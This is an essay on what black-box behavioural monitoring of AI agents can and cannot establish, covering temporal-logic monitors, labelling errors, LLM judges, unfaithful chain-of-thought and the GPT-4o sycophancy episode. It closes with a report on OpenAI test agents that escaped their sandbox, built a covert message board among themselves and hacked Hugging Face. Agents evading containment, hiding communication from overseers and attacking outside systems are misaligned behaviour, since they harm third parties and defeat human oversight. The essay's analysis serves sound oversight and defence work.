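# Limits of Black-Box Behavioural Monitoring for AI Systems

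## What black-box monitoring is and what it is used to claim

Black-box behavioural monitoring checks a running AI system using only its inputs, outputs and actions. A person or program compares these with a written rule, called the specification. Nobody examines the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, or the activity inside the model as it works out an answer. Companies that build products on another firm's language model often have to rely on this kind of monitoring because they cannot see inside the model. They would also like to draw strong conclusions from the results. A month without alarms looks like evidence that a system is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on several assumptions that the alarm log does not contain.

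A company might connect a language model to its email and payment system and use it as a purchasing agent. In this invented example, the agent handles 200,000 sessions a month under two rules: "no payment above $10,000 without human authorisation" and "every valid invoice is eventually paid". Both rules follow examples in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a paper on checking language-model products against rules about the order and timing of events.

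### The system, the trace and the monitor

Alamdari and colleagues treat the system as a function M. At each time step t it receives an input i_t and produces an output o_t, which may depend on everything that came before:

o_t = M(i_1, o_1, i_2, o_2, …, i_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, i_t)

An input may be empty, so the definition also covers a model that writes several sentences or takes several actions without receiving anything in between. For the purchasing agent, the inputs are emails, invoices and replies from the payment system. The outputs are messages and actions, such as an order to pay. The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs and outputs up to a given moment.

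A monitor is a program that computes a second function, f, from the trace to a verdict. The verdict can be a number, but the paper mostly uses three values: satisfied, violated, and not yet satisfied or violated. The third is for unfinished cases, such as an invoice that arrived yesterday. In the paper, a language model labels the events and a logical formula checks their order, but a human clerk with a checklist could also compute f. Because f doesn't refer to the inside of M, the company could replace its model with a competitor's and keep the same monitor.

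### Live monitoring, log audits and tests before release

A live monitor produces verdicts while the system runs, so someone can in principle stop a payment before it leaves the account. A log audit happens afterwards. In Alamdari and colleagues' formal definition, a log auditor applies the monitor's function f to the first step of the log, then to the first two steps, and so on to the end, and returns the full list of verdicts. Any monitor can therefore serve as a log auditor. An audit allows time for slower checks and an independent examiner, but it comes too late to stop the payment.

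"Audit" also has wider uses, so a buyer who hears that an agent "passed an audit" should ask which kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the word for any systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed beforehand. The evaluation can be retrospective, looking at past behaviour, or prospective, looking at a system before deployment or in situations that have not yet come up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a much larger exercise in which outside experts verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff.

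Testing before release differs from monitoring in who picks the inputs. A tester can send the purchasing agent a forged authorisation from the finance director without waiting for a real forgery, but has to think of it first and may have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had at most a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A monitor can run for years on real work, but it receives only the situations that users and suppliers happen to create.

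### Access, and the awkward case of written reasoning

"Access" means what a checker can see or do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs of one's own design and study the outputs. A pure monitor has less access than that, since it only watches. White-box access covers a model's weights or internal activity, though Casper and colleagues keep the term for full access and call partial views "grey-box". They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about how the developer built the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. Whether black-box access is enough for an audit is disputed.

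Written reasoning does not fit neatly into this scheme. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the model produces it as text, Charnock and colleagues list the raw chain of thought under black-box access. But outside evaluators can read it only sometimes, and ordinary customers of the large hosted models generally cannot. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, customers can see a summary of the reasoning but never the raw version. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same restriction and gives safety as the reason. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do expose their raw reasoning, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* states that its hosted models will not offer it "for the time being". So the maker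 of a hosted model might be able to monitor the purchasing agent's reasoning while the company that runs the agent sees only a summary or no reasoning at all.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes even the raw text as a rendering in words of an internal flow of information, one that can omit or distort what influenced the answer. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers inserted a hint into the prompt. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that models often answered in line with the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

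Du and colleagues restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning to measure how far each step changed its chance of reaching the answer it had originally given. In one geometry problem, two sentences of self-checking looked equally important, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models that judged the steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed.

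The gap varies with the task. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models and could read the final answer from internal activity far earlier than a monitor could find it in the text, especially on easy recall questions. On hard, multi-step questions, they found what looked like genuine reasoning. Du and colleagues cite work in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Much of a purchasing agent's work is probably closer to the easy questions, which would make its written reasoning a weaker guide than one might hope.

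### Why monitor from outside at all

The practical case for black-box monitoring starts with the companies that deploy AI products. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the rules that matter to a product depend on the product, the sector and the country, and no model developer will check whether a particular company pays its invoices. By their account, small and medium-sized firms must largely work out for themselves what due diligence requires. Companies can still be liable for what their AI products do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements its chatbot made to a customer.

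Black-box monitoring works without the help of the model's developer. It can therefore be used on closed models, which include many of the most capable ones, and it still works when the model is replaced. However, it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the product, because they hold the logs. Without those logs, an outsider can only send test queries.

The better argument, to my mind's eye of any sceptical buyer, concerns what kind of evidence behaviour is.

 

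Cen and Alur stress that two models with the same training data or architecture can behave very differently. Observing a finished model can therefore settle what it does in a way that documents about how it was built cannot. Cen and Alur call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That is too strong for tests, and their own list of open problems includes ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system. A monitor on live traffic avoids much of this difficulty because it records deployed behaviour. But it reveals nothing about the developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, two blind spots that Cen and Alur acknowledge.

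### Three claims from one clean record

Suppose the purchasing agent gets through a month without an alarm. Its owner might then make any of these claims:

- The monitor flagged no violation.
- The agent committed no violation.
- The agent is safe.

Anyone with the monitor's log can check the claim about flags, but the claim about what the agent did depends on three further conditions. First, all of the agent's relevant activity must have reached the monitor. If 5% of sessions ran through a payment route that the monitor does not cover, the clean record leaves out 10,000 sessions. Second, the monitor must have classified events correctly, which can require a judgement about whether a manager's "fine by me" counts as authorisation. Third, the rule as written must match the rule as meant. An agent that splits a $12,000 bill into two payments of $6,000 breaks no rule about payments above $10,000.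 The invoice rule also sets no deadline, so an invoice unpaid since March is still not a violation, and the monitor could never have raised an alarm under that rule.

Even if all of that holds and the agent did keep both rules for the month, the owner must make two further assumptions to call it safe. The first is that the two rules cover the harms that matter. An agent could keep both and still email a supplier's bank details to a stranger. The second is that next month will resemble this one. In the formal model, the record shows what M did on the histories that occurred, while safety depends on what M would do on histories that have yet to occur. Some of those may contain a trigger, a condition under which a system that otherwise behaves safely behaves unsafely. The system may also change. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users can make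 an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when a key assumption fails. It would be sensible to require the same of monitoring reports.

Cen and Alur put part of this in statistical terms. If an auditor presumes that a system complies, evidence can overturn the presumption, but no amount of evidence can confirm it with statistical significance. An auditor who finds nothing has only failed to reject the presumption. If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance, the provider must produce enough evidence to overturn that. When the owner of the purchasing agent reports an uneventful month as proof of good conduct, they have usually presumed compliance without saying so.

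### Three concerns in a limitations passage

Alamdari and colleagues do not claim that their monitors make a system safe. In a short limitations passage near the end of their paper, they write that "Black-box behavioral monitoring cannot detect all failure modes". They warn that "Overconfidence in monitoring technology could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems" and add that monitoring "could even be used to assess compliance with malicious specifications". They do not develop these concerns.

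Undetected failures, overconfidence and malicious specifications are separate concerns. Undetected failures are a weakness of the method, and better labelling or fuller logs would remove some of them. Overconfidence is a mistake people make when interpreting the results, typically by reading "the monitor flagged nothing" as "the agent is safe". A malicious specification can cause harm even when the monitor works perfectly and people interpret its results correctly. For example, if a company told its agent never to pay suppliers who had complained about late payment, and the agent obeyed, the monitor would correctly report that the agent had followed its instructions.

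## Turning a requirement into a check on the trace

A monitor needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply. Writing the purchasing agent's two rules formally reveals a large difference that is easy to miss in English. A monitor can catch a breach of "no payment above $10,000 without human authorisation" at the moment of payment, but the formula for "every valid invoice is eventually paid" shows why that rule can never raise an alarm.

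### Two rules over five steps

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is ordinary true-or-false logic with extra operators for time. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and engineers now use it widely to specify and verify software and hardware. Its building blocks are propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. The purchasing agent needs four:

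- *big*: the agent is making a payment above $10,000.
- *auth*: a human has authorised the payment that the agent is making.
- *received*: a valid invoice has arrived from a particular supplier.
- *paid*: the agent is paying everything it owes that supplier.

With □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and → for "if … then", the two rules become:

P = □(big → auth)

Q = □(received → ◇paid)

Q covers one supplier, so the monitor needs a separate copy of Q for each supplier. If all suppliers shared a single *paid* label, the monitor would treat a payment to one as settling the debts to all. Authorisations have the same problem. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), a paper on connecting monitors to AI agents, points out that a monitor can confuse approval for one task with approval for another unless it keeps track of which task is which.

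Alamdari and colleagues call their method TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. After each step, TRAC rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This rewriting is called progression, and three of its rules do most of the work:

- A proposition becomes True if the labeller assigned it to the current step, and False otherwise.
- □φ becomes "φ, rewritten for this step, and □φ".
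- ◇φ becomes "φ, rewritten for this step, or ◇φ".

Here φ stands for any formula, and "a → b" means "not a, or b". The table shows both rules applied to an invented trace.

| Step | What happens | True propositions | What remains of P | What remains of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's $4,000 invoice arrives | received | P | ◇paid and Q |
| 2 | The finance manager writes "fine by me" about a $15,000 order from another firm | none | P | ◇paid and Q |
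| 3 | The agent pays the $15,000 | big, auth | P | ◇paid and Q |
| 4 | The agent pays the $4,000 | paid | P | Q |
| 5 | The agent pays $12,000 to a third firm without asking anyone | big | False | Q |

At step 1, *received* is true and *paid* is false, so "received → ◇paid" simplifies to ◇paid. The monitor carries this obligation forward unchanged until step 4, when *paid* becomes true and the obligation is met. At step 5, *big* is true and *auth* is false, so "big → auth" becomes False. "False and P" is also False, whatever happens later.

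An LTL formula describes an endless sequence of steps, but a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart address this mismatch in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* by defining the monitor's three verdicts, which Alamdari and colleagues adopt. The verdict is "violated" if every possible continuation of the trace breaks the rule, "satisfied" if every one keeps it, and "undecided" otherwise. In the example, P is undecided for four steps and violated at the fifth. The single debt ◇paid is satisfied at step 4, and Q is undecided throughout.

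TRAC also stores the steps at which the formula changed, along with their inputs and outputs. For P, the formula changed only at step 5, so an examiner can go straight to the $12,000 payment.

Basic TRAC reports P as violated forever after step 5, so it can't count later breaches. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a variant that restores the original rule after each verdict of violated or satisfied. But if the company has joined P and Q into one formula, which the TRAC paper allows, and the agent makes an unauthorised payment while an invoice is outstanding, the reset would erase the record of the outstanding invoice along with the violation. Ferrando warns more generally that a reset can remove approvals, revocations and other history that the monitor still needs. Keeping a separate formula for each rule, which the TRAC paper also allows, avoids this particular loss.

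The second detail is that plain progression can miss contradictions between rules. Suppose the company forbids any payment to a certain supplier, and a valid invoice then arrives from that supplier. The remaining requirement is "◇paid and □(not paid)". No future can satisfy both halves, yet plain progression copies them forward at every step and reports the case as undecided. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that progression misses some verdicts. They cite earlier work reporting that such cases seldom occur in real specifications, but contradictory instructions are not rare in companies.

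*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) remedies this by testing at every step whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy what remains of the rule. Its monitor would report the contradiction as soon as the invoice arrived. The usual alternative is to compile the rule in advance into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The new method handled 18% more benchmark problems than the automaton, because large formulas made the compilation run out of time. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast.

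Rules about amounts of money are harder to check. When rules include arithmetic that links one step to another, no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case, although the new method finishes for several useful classes of rule. The company can often avoid this problem by doing the arithmetic in ordinary code. To catch a $12,000 bill split into two payments of $6,000, that code could add up the week's payments to each supplier and pass the monitor a single label, "over $10,000 this week".

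### What a finite trace can settle

P is a prohibition, so a finite record can show the step at which the agent broke it, but not that the agent will always keep it. For Q, a finite record can't show either that the agent broke the rule or that it will keep it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this for the general rule "every request is eventually acknowledged", which has the same form. After any finite log, requests could arrive forever with none acknowledged, which would break the rule, or an acknowledgement could follow at every step, which would keep it. Because both futures are always possible, the paper concludes that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property".

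That conclusion is too strong for practical purposes. The verdict on Q never changes, but the leftover formula does. During steps 1 to 3 it contains ◇paid, which works like an entry in a list of unpaid suppliers. Winkler and colleagues make this information part of the verdict by working with traces that end. Their monitor has four verdicts: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. Q is currently violated after steps 1 to 3 and currently satisfied after steps 4 and 5. Every rule is monitorable in this setting, but an invoice unpaid since March would still only be "currently violated", so someone has to decide how long is too long.

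A deadline builds the decision into the rule. With ○ for "at the next step", a limit of three steps looks like this:

□(received → (paid or ○(paid or ○(paid or ○paid))))

The invoice that arrived at step 1 must be paid by step 4, and the agent pays it just in time. If the agent had waited until step 5, the formula would have become False at step 4. The amended rule behaves like the payment limit in that a monitor can catch every breach. The monitor can also confirm that the agent paid a particular invoice on time, but not that it will pay all future invoices on time.

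However, a count of steps doesn't measure days. Ferrando warns that a limit counted in steps depends on which events reach the monitor. If a filter removes routine status messages to save money, fewer steps separate an invoice from its payment, and a late payment can look on time. Checking a 30-day limit requires a measure of time, either in the labels or in a timed version of the logic, such as the TLTL in the title of Bauer and colleagues' paper.

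Researchers call a rule "monitorable" if a monitor can reach a verdict on it, but their definitions differ. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) sets out one by Pnueli and Zaks, under which a rule is monitorable after the trace so far if at least one continuation would let the monitor conclude "satisfied" or "violated". P meets this definition after any trace on which the agent has kept it, because an unauthorised payment could always come next, but Q never meets it.

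A rule can be monitorable at the start of a trace and stop being so later. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) discusses a rule that translates roughly as "either a manager vets the supplier before the first order, or auditors keep reviewing the account forever". If the vetting comes first, the monitor can report the rule as satisfied. If the order comes first, the monitor will never reach a verdict. The rule counts as monitorable if a verdict only has to be possible after some traces, but not if it has to be possible after every trace. According to the paper, Pnueli and Zaks probably intended the more generous definition. A buyer should insist on the stricter one, because under the generous definition a rule can be called "monitorable" even if its monitor may permanently lose the ability to reach a verdict partway through a trace.

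The definition becomes more demanding when the monitor receives only part of what happens. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, requires that after every possible observation, some further observation would let the monitor determine the answer. What the monitor can infer depends partly on which runs the system can produce. The notes assume a mathematical model of the system that describes those runs, but nobody has such a model for a large language model.

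Reading the agent's code would help with many particular programs, but not in general. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper who may read a program's code and run it for as long as they like before deciding whether to allow it. The gatekeeper can eventually confirm any violation of a "never" rule, but no checking procedure can confirm that every compliant program complies. For example, a program could search for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. To clear that program, the gatekeeper would have to know that the puzzle has no solution. For rules of the form "every customer eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

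Pérez-Acle's theorems describe the worst case. He does not claim that deployed agents fail, and in his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from deliberately awkward programs rather than typical ones. He also proves that a time limit makes every such rule checkable, but for some programs a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit. A company that wants assurance about a year of behaviour could therefore need to run some programs for close to a year.

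### Rules that compare two runs

Some rules can't be checked on a single trace, even with a deadline. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, with the rule that two applicants who differ only in sex must receive the same decision. If the model refuses a woman a loan, it has broken the rule only if it would have approved a man with the same file. The trace of her application contains only her file and the refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model broke the rule.

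In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) explain that LTL describes one run at a time, so it can't express many requirements that compare runs. Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. These include many security policies, such as the rule that a system's public output must not depend on a secret. Clarkson and colleagues extended LTL to create HyperLTL, which can refer to several runs at once. In words, the bank's rule would begin "for every run and every other run, if the two files differ only in sex …".

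Even once the rule is written down, checking it requires a second run. The bank could produce one by submitting each file twice with the sex changed, but that is testing, which requires more access than monitoring. An auditor could instead search the logs for pairs of real applicants who match in everything but sex. Few pairs match exactly, and if the model remembers earlier cases, its history will differ between the two applicants. Many language models also give varying answers to identical inputs, so different decisions for a single pair may be due to chance. The bank would then have to rewrite its rule in terms of approval rates. Alamdari and colleagues leave quantitative properties such as fairness to future work.

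Even with both runs, an observer may never be able to reach a conclusion. In Pérez-Acle's version of the secrecy rule, a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the observer can't tell whether that run has finished or is just slow. Pérez-Acle shows that without a time limit, no procedure can confirm every leak, and none can confirm every program that keeps the secret.

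### The labeller decides what the logic can find

The labels in the five-step table were treated as given. That is often reasonable in a conventional monitor, where a label might record whether a traffic light is red. But a language-model product produces text, so a person or program must decide whether "fine by me" authorised the $15,000 payment. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound: if it returns "violated", no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can break it. The proof assumes a perfect labeller, which never assigns a false proposition or omits a relevant one.

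If the labeller overlooks the manager's email, step 3 gets the label *big* but not *auth*. P then becomes False two steps early, and the monitor reports a violation that the agent didn't commit. Basic TRAC keeps reporting "violated" from then on, so the real violation at step 5 doesn't change its output. With the reset, the monitor reports both the false violation at step 3 and the real one at step 5.

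Other errors hide violations. If the labeller misses *big* at step 5, P stays undecided and the $12,000 payment raises no alarm. A false *paid* at step 2 cancels the supplier's debt, and TRAC cannot restore it later. In all of these cases, the rewriting is correct but uses the wrong labels.

The agent can also cause labelling errors, deliberately or not. If it writes "approved by finance" before the $12,000 payment, a careless labeller might assign *auth*. Ferrando insists that a model's claim that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. He also proves, more generally, that if two histories look identical to a monitor but call for different verdicts, the monitor cannot get both right. A labeller that reads only the agent's messages could have this problem if the approval is real in one session and invented in another. A better design would take *big* from the amount field in the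 payment system and *auth* from a record that only the finance department can create, so neither label would need a language model.

When language models do the labelling, their accuracy varies by task. Alamdari and colleagues tested six models in three simulated environments. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, all six were 98% or 99% accurate. In TextWorld, a cooking game, the smallest model was 87% accurate and the others were 98% or 99% accurate. In Trucks, a delivery-planning problem, all six were between 77% and 79% accurate.

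The paper calls language models "highly effective" as labellers, but this description fits Trucks less well than the other two environments. In Trucks, the smallest model did about as well as the largest, so using a stronger labeller wouldn't have helped. One possible reason is that some of the Trucks rules depend on which parts of the truck are empty, and a labeller can't tell that from a single line such as "load package 4".

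Even with 98% labelling accuracy, a session that needed 50 labels would have all of them right only about 36% of the time if errors were independent. Many errors wouldn't affect a verdict, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how many would, or whether those errors would cause false alarms or hide violations.

### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English, and ask it what went wrong. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their own approach. They told several language models to follow certain rules while acting as agents in the three environments. In Trucks, for example, the agent had to deliver package 3 before package 2. In TextWorld, it could take the knife only if it then cut something within four steps. The agents broke some of the rules, and different auditors tried to find the violations in the logs.

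Some auditors were language models judging the log directly, either with or without examples of violations. Others also received a perfect list of the propositions true at each step. TRAC used a language model only as labeller and left the reasoning about order to the logic. The researchers scored each auditor over 40 runs using F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with sensitivity:

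F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

An auditor with a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 50% would score 0.64.

TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and with a small model as labeller it matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising the events themselves.

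The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The correct answers came from TRAC, using the reset variant and perfect labels, so a judge also had to follow TRAC's conventions to score well. Suppose a package may be loaded at most once and the agent loads it three times. Under the published algorithm, the second load breaks the rule and triggers a reset, so the third load counts as a first. A judge that flagged the third load, as many people would, would be marked wrong. F1 also combines missed violations and false accusations into one score, while a safety claim depends mainly on the missed violations.

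A second set of experiments avoids most of these objections. The researchers generated random sequences of events such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and asked whether each sequence satisfied a rule. Recognising the events was trivial. Half the sequences satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The simple rule required A to happen and B to happen later. A complex rule branched repeatedly into alternatives, giving 16 possible paths.

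The researchers then varied the number of steps between A and B from 1 to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 steps and fell to nearly random performance, while the most capable models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the capable models lost accuracy in a similar way, and the smaller ones did no better than guessing. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, mainly for the smaller models on the simple rule and for all models on the complex one. Stating the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy.

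The models named in the paper, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably stay accurate over longer gaps than these figures show. The judges also had no tools, whereas a current model could write a short program to check the order of events. But that would divide the work as the paper does, with a language model reading the text and exact code tracking the order.

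Judges can do well on other tasks. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex unlabelled records of programs playing the arcade game Seaquest. The researchers had altered the game in some episodes. Codex correctly reported a change in all 120 episodes in which the program was failing, and reported no change in any of the unaltered episodes. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing episodes and in 9% of the episodes with a harmless alteration.

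This result is much better than the one for ordering rules, but the task was easier. A program counted as failing only if it lost more than half of its usual score. A drop that large leaves many signs in the record, whereas a single unauthorised payment among thousands of proper ones may leave only one. Companies could reasonably use both methods, with a language model to detect general problems and exact code to check the most important rules.

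TRAC can also try to prevent violations. Before the agent acts, the monitor samples several possible continuations (three steps long in the experiments) and estimates the chance of a violation. If the risk is too high, it can choose the best of five alternative outputs, remind the agent of the rule it is about to break, or hand the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment tested, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The forecasts assume that no new input arrives during the sampled steps, so for a purchasing agent they leave out the supplier's next email, which is often what leads to a violation.

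### Harm that no rule named

So far we have assumed that the rules are right and that the difficulty is checking them. But even a monitor with perfect labels and sound logic will not flag harm that no rule prohibits.

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The version it released on 25 April 2025 was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

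Before the release, the standard evaluations were generally positive, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The fault became clear only after the release, as OpenAI watched how people used the model and read their feedback.

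These checks took place before release, but a live monitor with the same gap would have done no better. A reply that praises a foolish business plan reveals no secrets and breaks no rule about dangerous instructions. User approval was also a poor substitute for the missing check, since people often enjoy flattery. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had restrained sycophancy.

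A company can add a rule after each failure, and OpenAI did promise to add evaluations for sycophancy. TRAC makes adding rules fairly easy because each rule is a separate formula, so the monitor doesn't have to be rebuilt. An auditor can also apply a new rule to old logs to find out how long the problem has existed. Over time the collection of rules should improve, much as building codes have improved after fires.

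But a new rule needs a proposition that a labeller can recognise. "The payment exceeds $10,000" is easy to label, but "the reply flatters the user at the expense of the truth" requires a judgement about every conversation, and a labeller might confuse flattery with ordinary kindness. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge two related limitations: it may be hard to identify every proposition that needs a label, and hard to turn a vague description into a formula.

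Learning from failures can also be slow. In the study by Cao and colleagues, AI agents wrote programs for five kinds of task and improved them over repeated rounds. Under the standard instructions, the agents also wrote checks meant to raise an alarm if the program's assumptions no longer held. When the researchers changed the environment, the checks in Codex's programs missed 52% of the resulting failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in a task that managed computer servers, and 89% in a task that compiled reports from several apps. They caught all eight failures in the survival game Craftax. Over three generations of the server programs, the share of missed failures fell from 95% to 79% and then to 64%.

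Most of the missed failures were visible in the records, in relationships between quantities that the checks never examined. Adding 32 such relationships to the checks eliminated most of the misses, even when the relationships were chosen at random. Telling Codex that it would be called back to fix a broken program only if its checks flagged a failure also reduced misses. New Seaquest programs written with this information missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. Three open models given the same information still missed between 84% and 100%.

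A much simpler check also did well, missing only 7% to 9% of the failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the server task. It raised an alarm whenever a program's success count fell below half its normal level. A company can use this kind of check without predicting how its system will fail, which makes it a better answer to unnamed harm than a longer list of prohibitions. But the check needs a measure of success that falls when things go wrong. The programs that compiled reports had no way to observe whether a report was correct, so the check could not be used on them. OpenAI had a measure of success, but it did not fall because users gave the sycophantic model good marks.

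Adding rules after failures also works only if someone notices the failures. Many ChatGPT users recognised the flattery within days and complained loudly. A purchasing agent that processes invoices overnight has no such audience. If it began emailing suppliers' bank details to strangers, the company might not find out until a supplier lost money.

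## Checking what the monitor sees and who acts on its alarms

Suppose the purchasing agent makes an unauthorised $12,000 payment and the company finds out a month later, although its rule was sound. The payment may have gone through a route that the monitor doesn't cover. The monitor may have received a record of the payment but failed to flag it, perhaps because of a labelling error. It may have flagged the payment, but the person on duty let the agent carry on. Or the log may have shown a $1,200 payment instead.

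The company loses the same money each time, but the fixes differ, so each failure needs a separate question and test. A more accurate labeller won't catch payments that never reach it, and fuller logs won't help if nobody acts on the alarms.

| Failure | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the activity never reached the monitor | Does every payment appear in the monitor's log? | Compare the log with the bank's statement, and send a harmless marked payment through every route |
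| Detection: the activity arrived, but the monitor didn't flag it | Does the monitor flag violations that it receives? | Plant known violations in ordinary traffic and count the flags |
| Response: the monitor flagged it, but nobody stopped the agent | Does someone with the authority to stop the agent do so in time? | Raise an alarm without warning staff, and time how long the agent keeps running |
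| Record: the log itself was false | Did the logged events happen as logged? | Compare a sample of entries with a record that the agent can't change |

The company can use the bank statement for two of these tests. To check coverage, it looks for payments on the statement that are missing from the log. To check the record, it compares the amounts and recipients of payments that appear in both. An agent that writes software has no bank statement, so its operator has to find or build a second record, such as network logs on a machine that the agent can't reach.

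### Early signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in the agents' transcripts and messages.

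The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to seal them off from the internet and from each other, but let them fetch software from an internal package store called Artifactory. It also left out the filters that normally stop its models from high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

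The first signs appeared two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training some of the agents. On 12 May, an agent left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and replied, so the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

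OpenAI mentions no action in response in its report, although it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered one. People had seen the behaviour, so this was a failure to respond. The failure mattered because the agents were in training. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents, and the agents that built the July message board came from a model trained during this period.

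On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store. The next day, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, which is a systematic search of a network for ways into its computers. Staff traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

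The nature of the test may help explain this decision. An ExploitGym agent is supposed to do roughly this kind of work, probing computers for weaknesses, so tracing the alarm to ExploitGym could have seemed enough to explain it. But the message board was not part of the exercise. 27 June is the clearest failure of response in the case because the tool had detected suspicious activity and the staff had understood much of it.

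The takeover of the package store is harder to classify because OpenAI doesn't explain whether its tools never received the evidence or received it without flagging it. The first alarm OpenAI describes came on 5 July, after the agents had produced so much traffic that the store stopped working late on 4 July. Staff who investigated found an administrator-level compromise, including a user account that nobody had authorised.

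This time OpenAI took the store offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt version with the known hole closed, and told the software's maker about the flaw. These measures dealt with the software, but when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the same kind of agent went back to the same kind of task. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. The staff who handled the June alert had known about the board for more than a week.

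### The July attack and who noticed it

About a day after the restart, agents were on the internet again. They soon built a new message board in the package store. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used it by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. From 11 July, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and eventually downloaded four private code repositories.

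OpenAI reports no alarm about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

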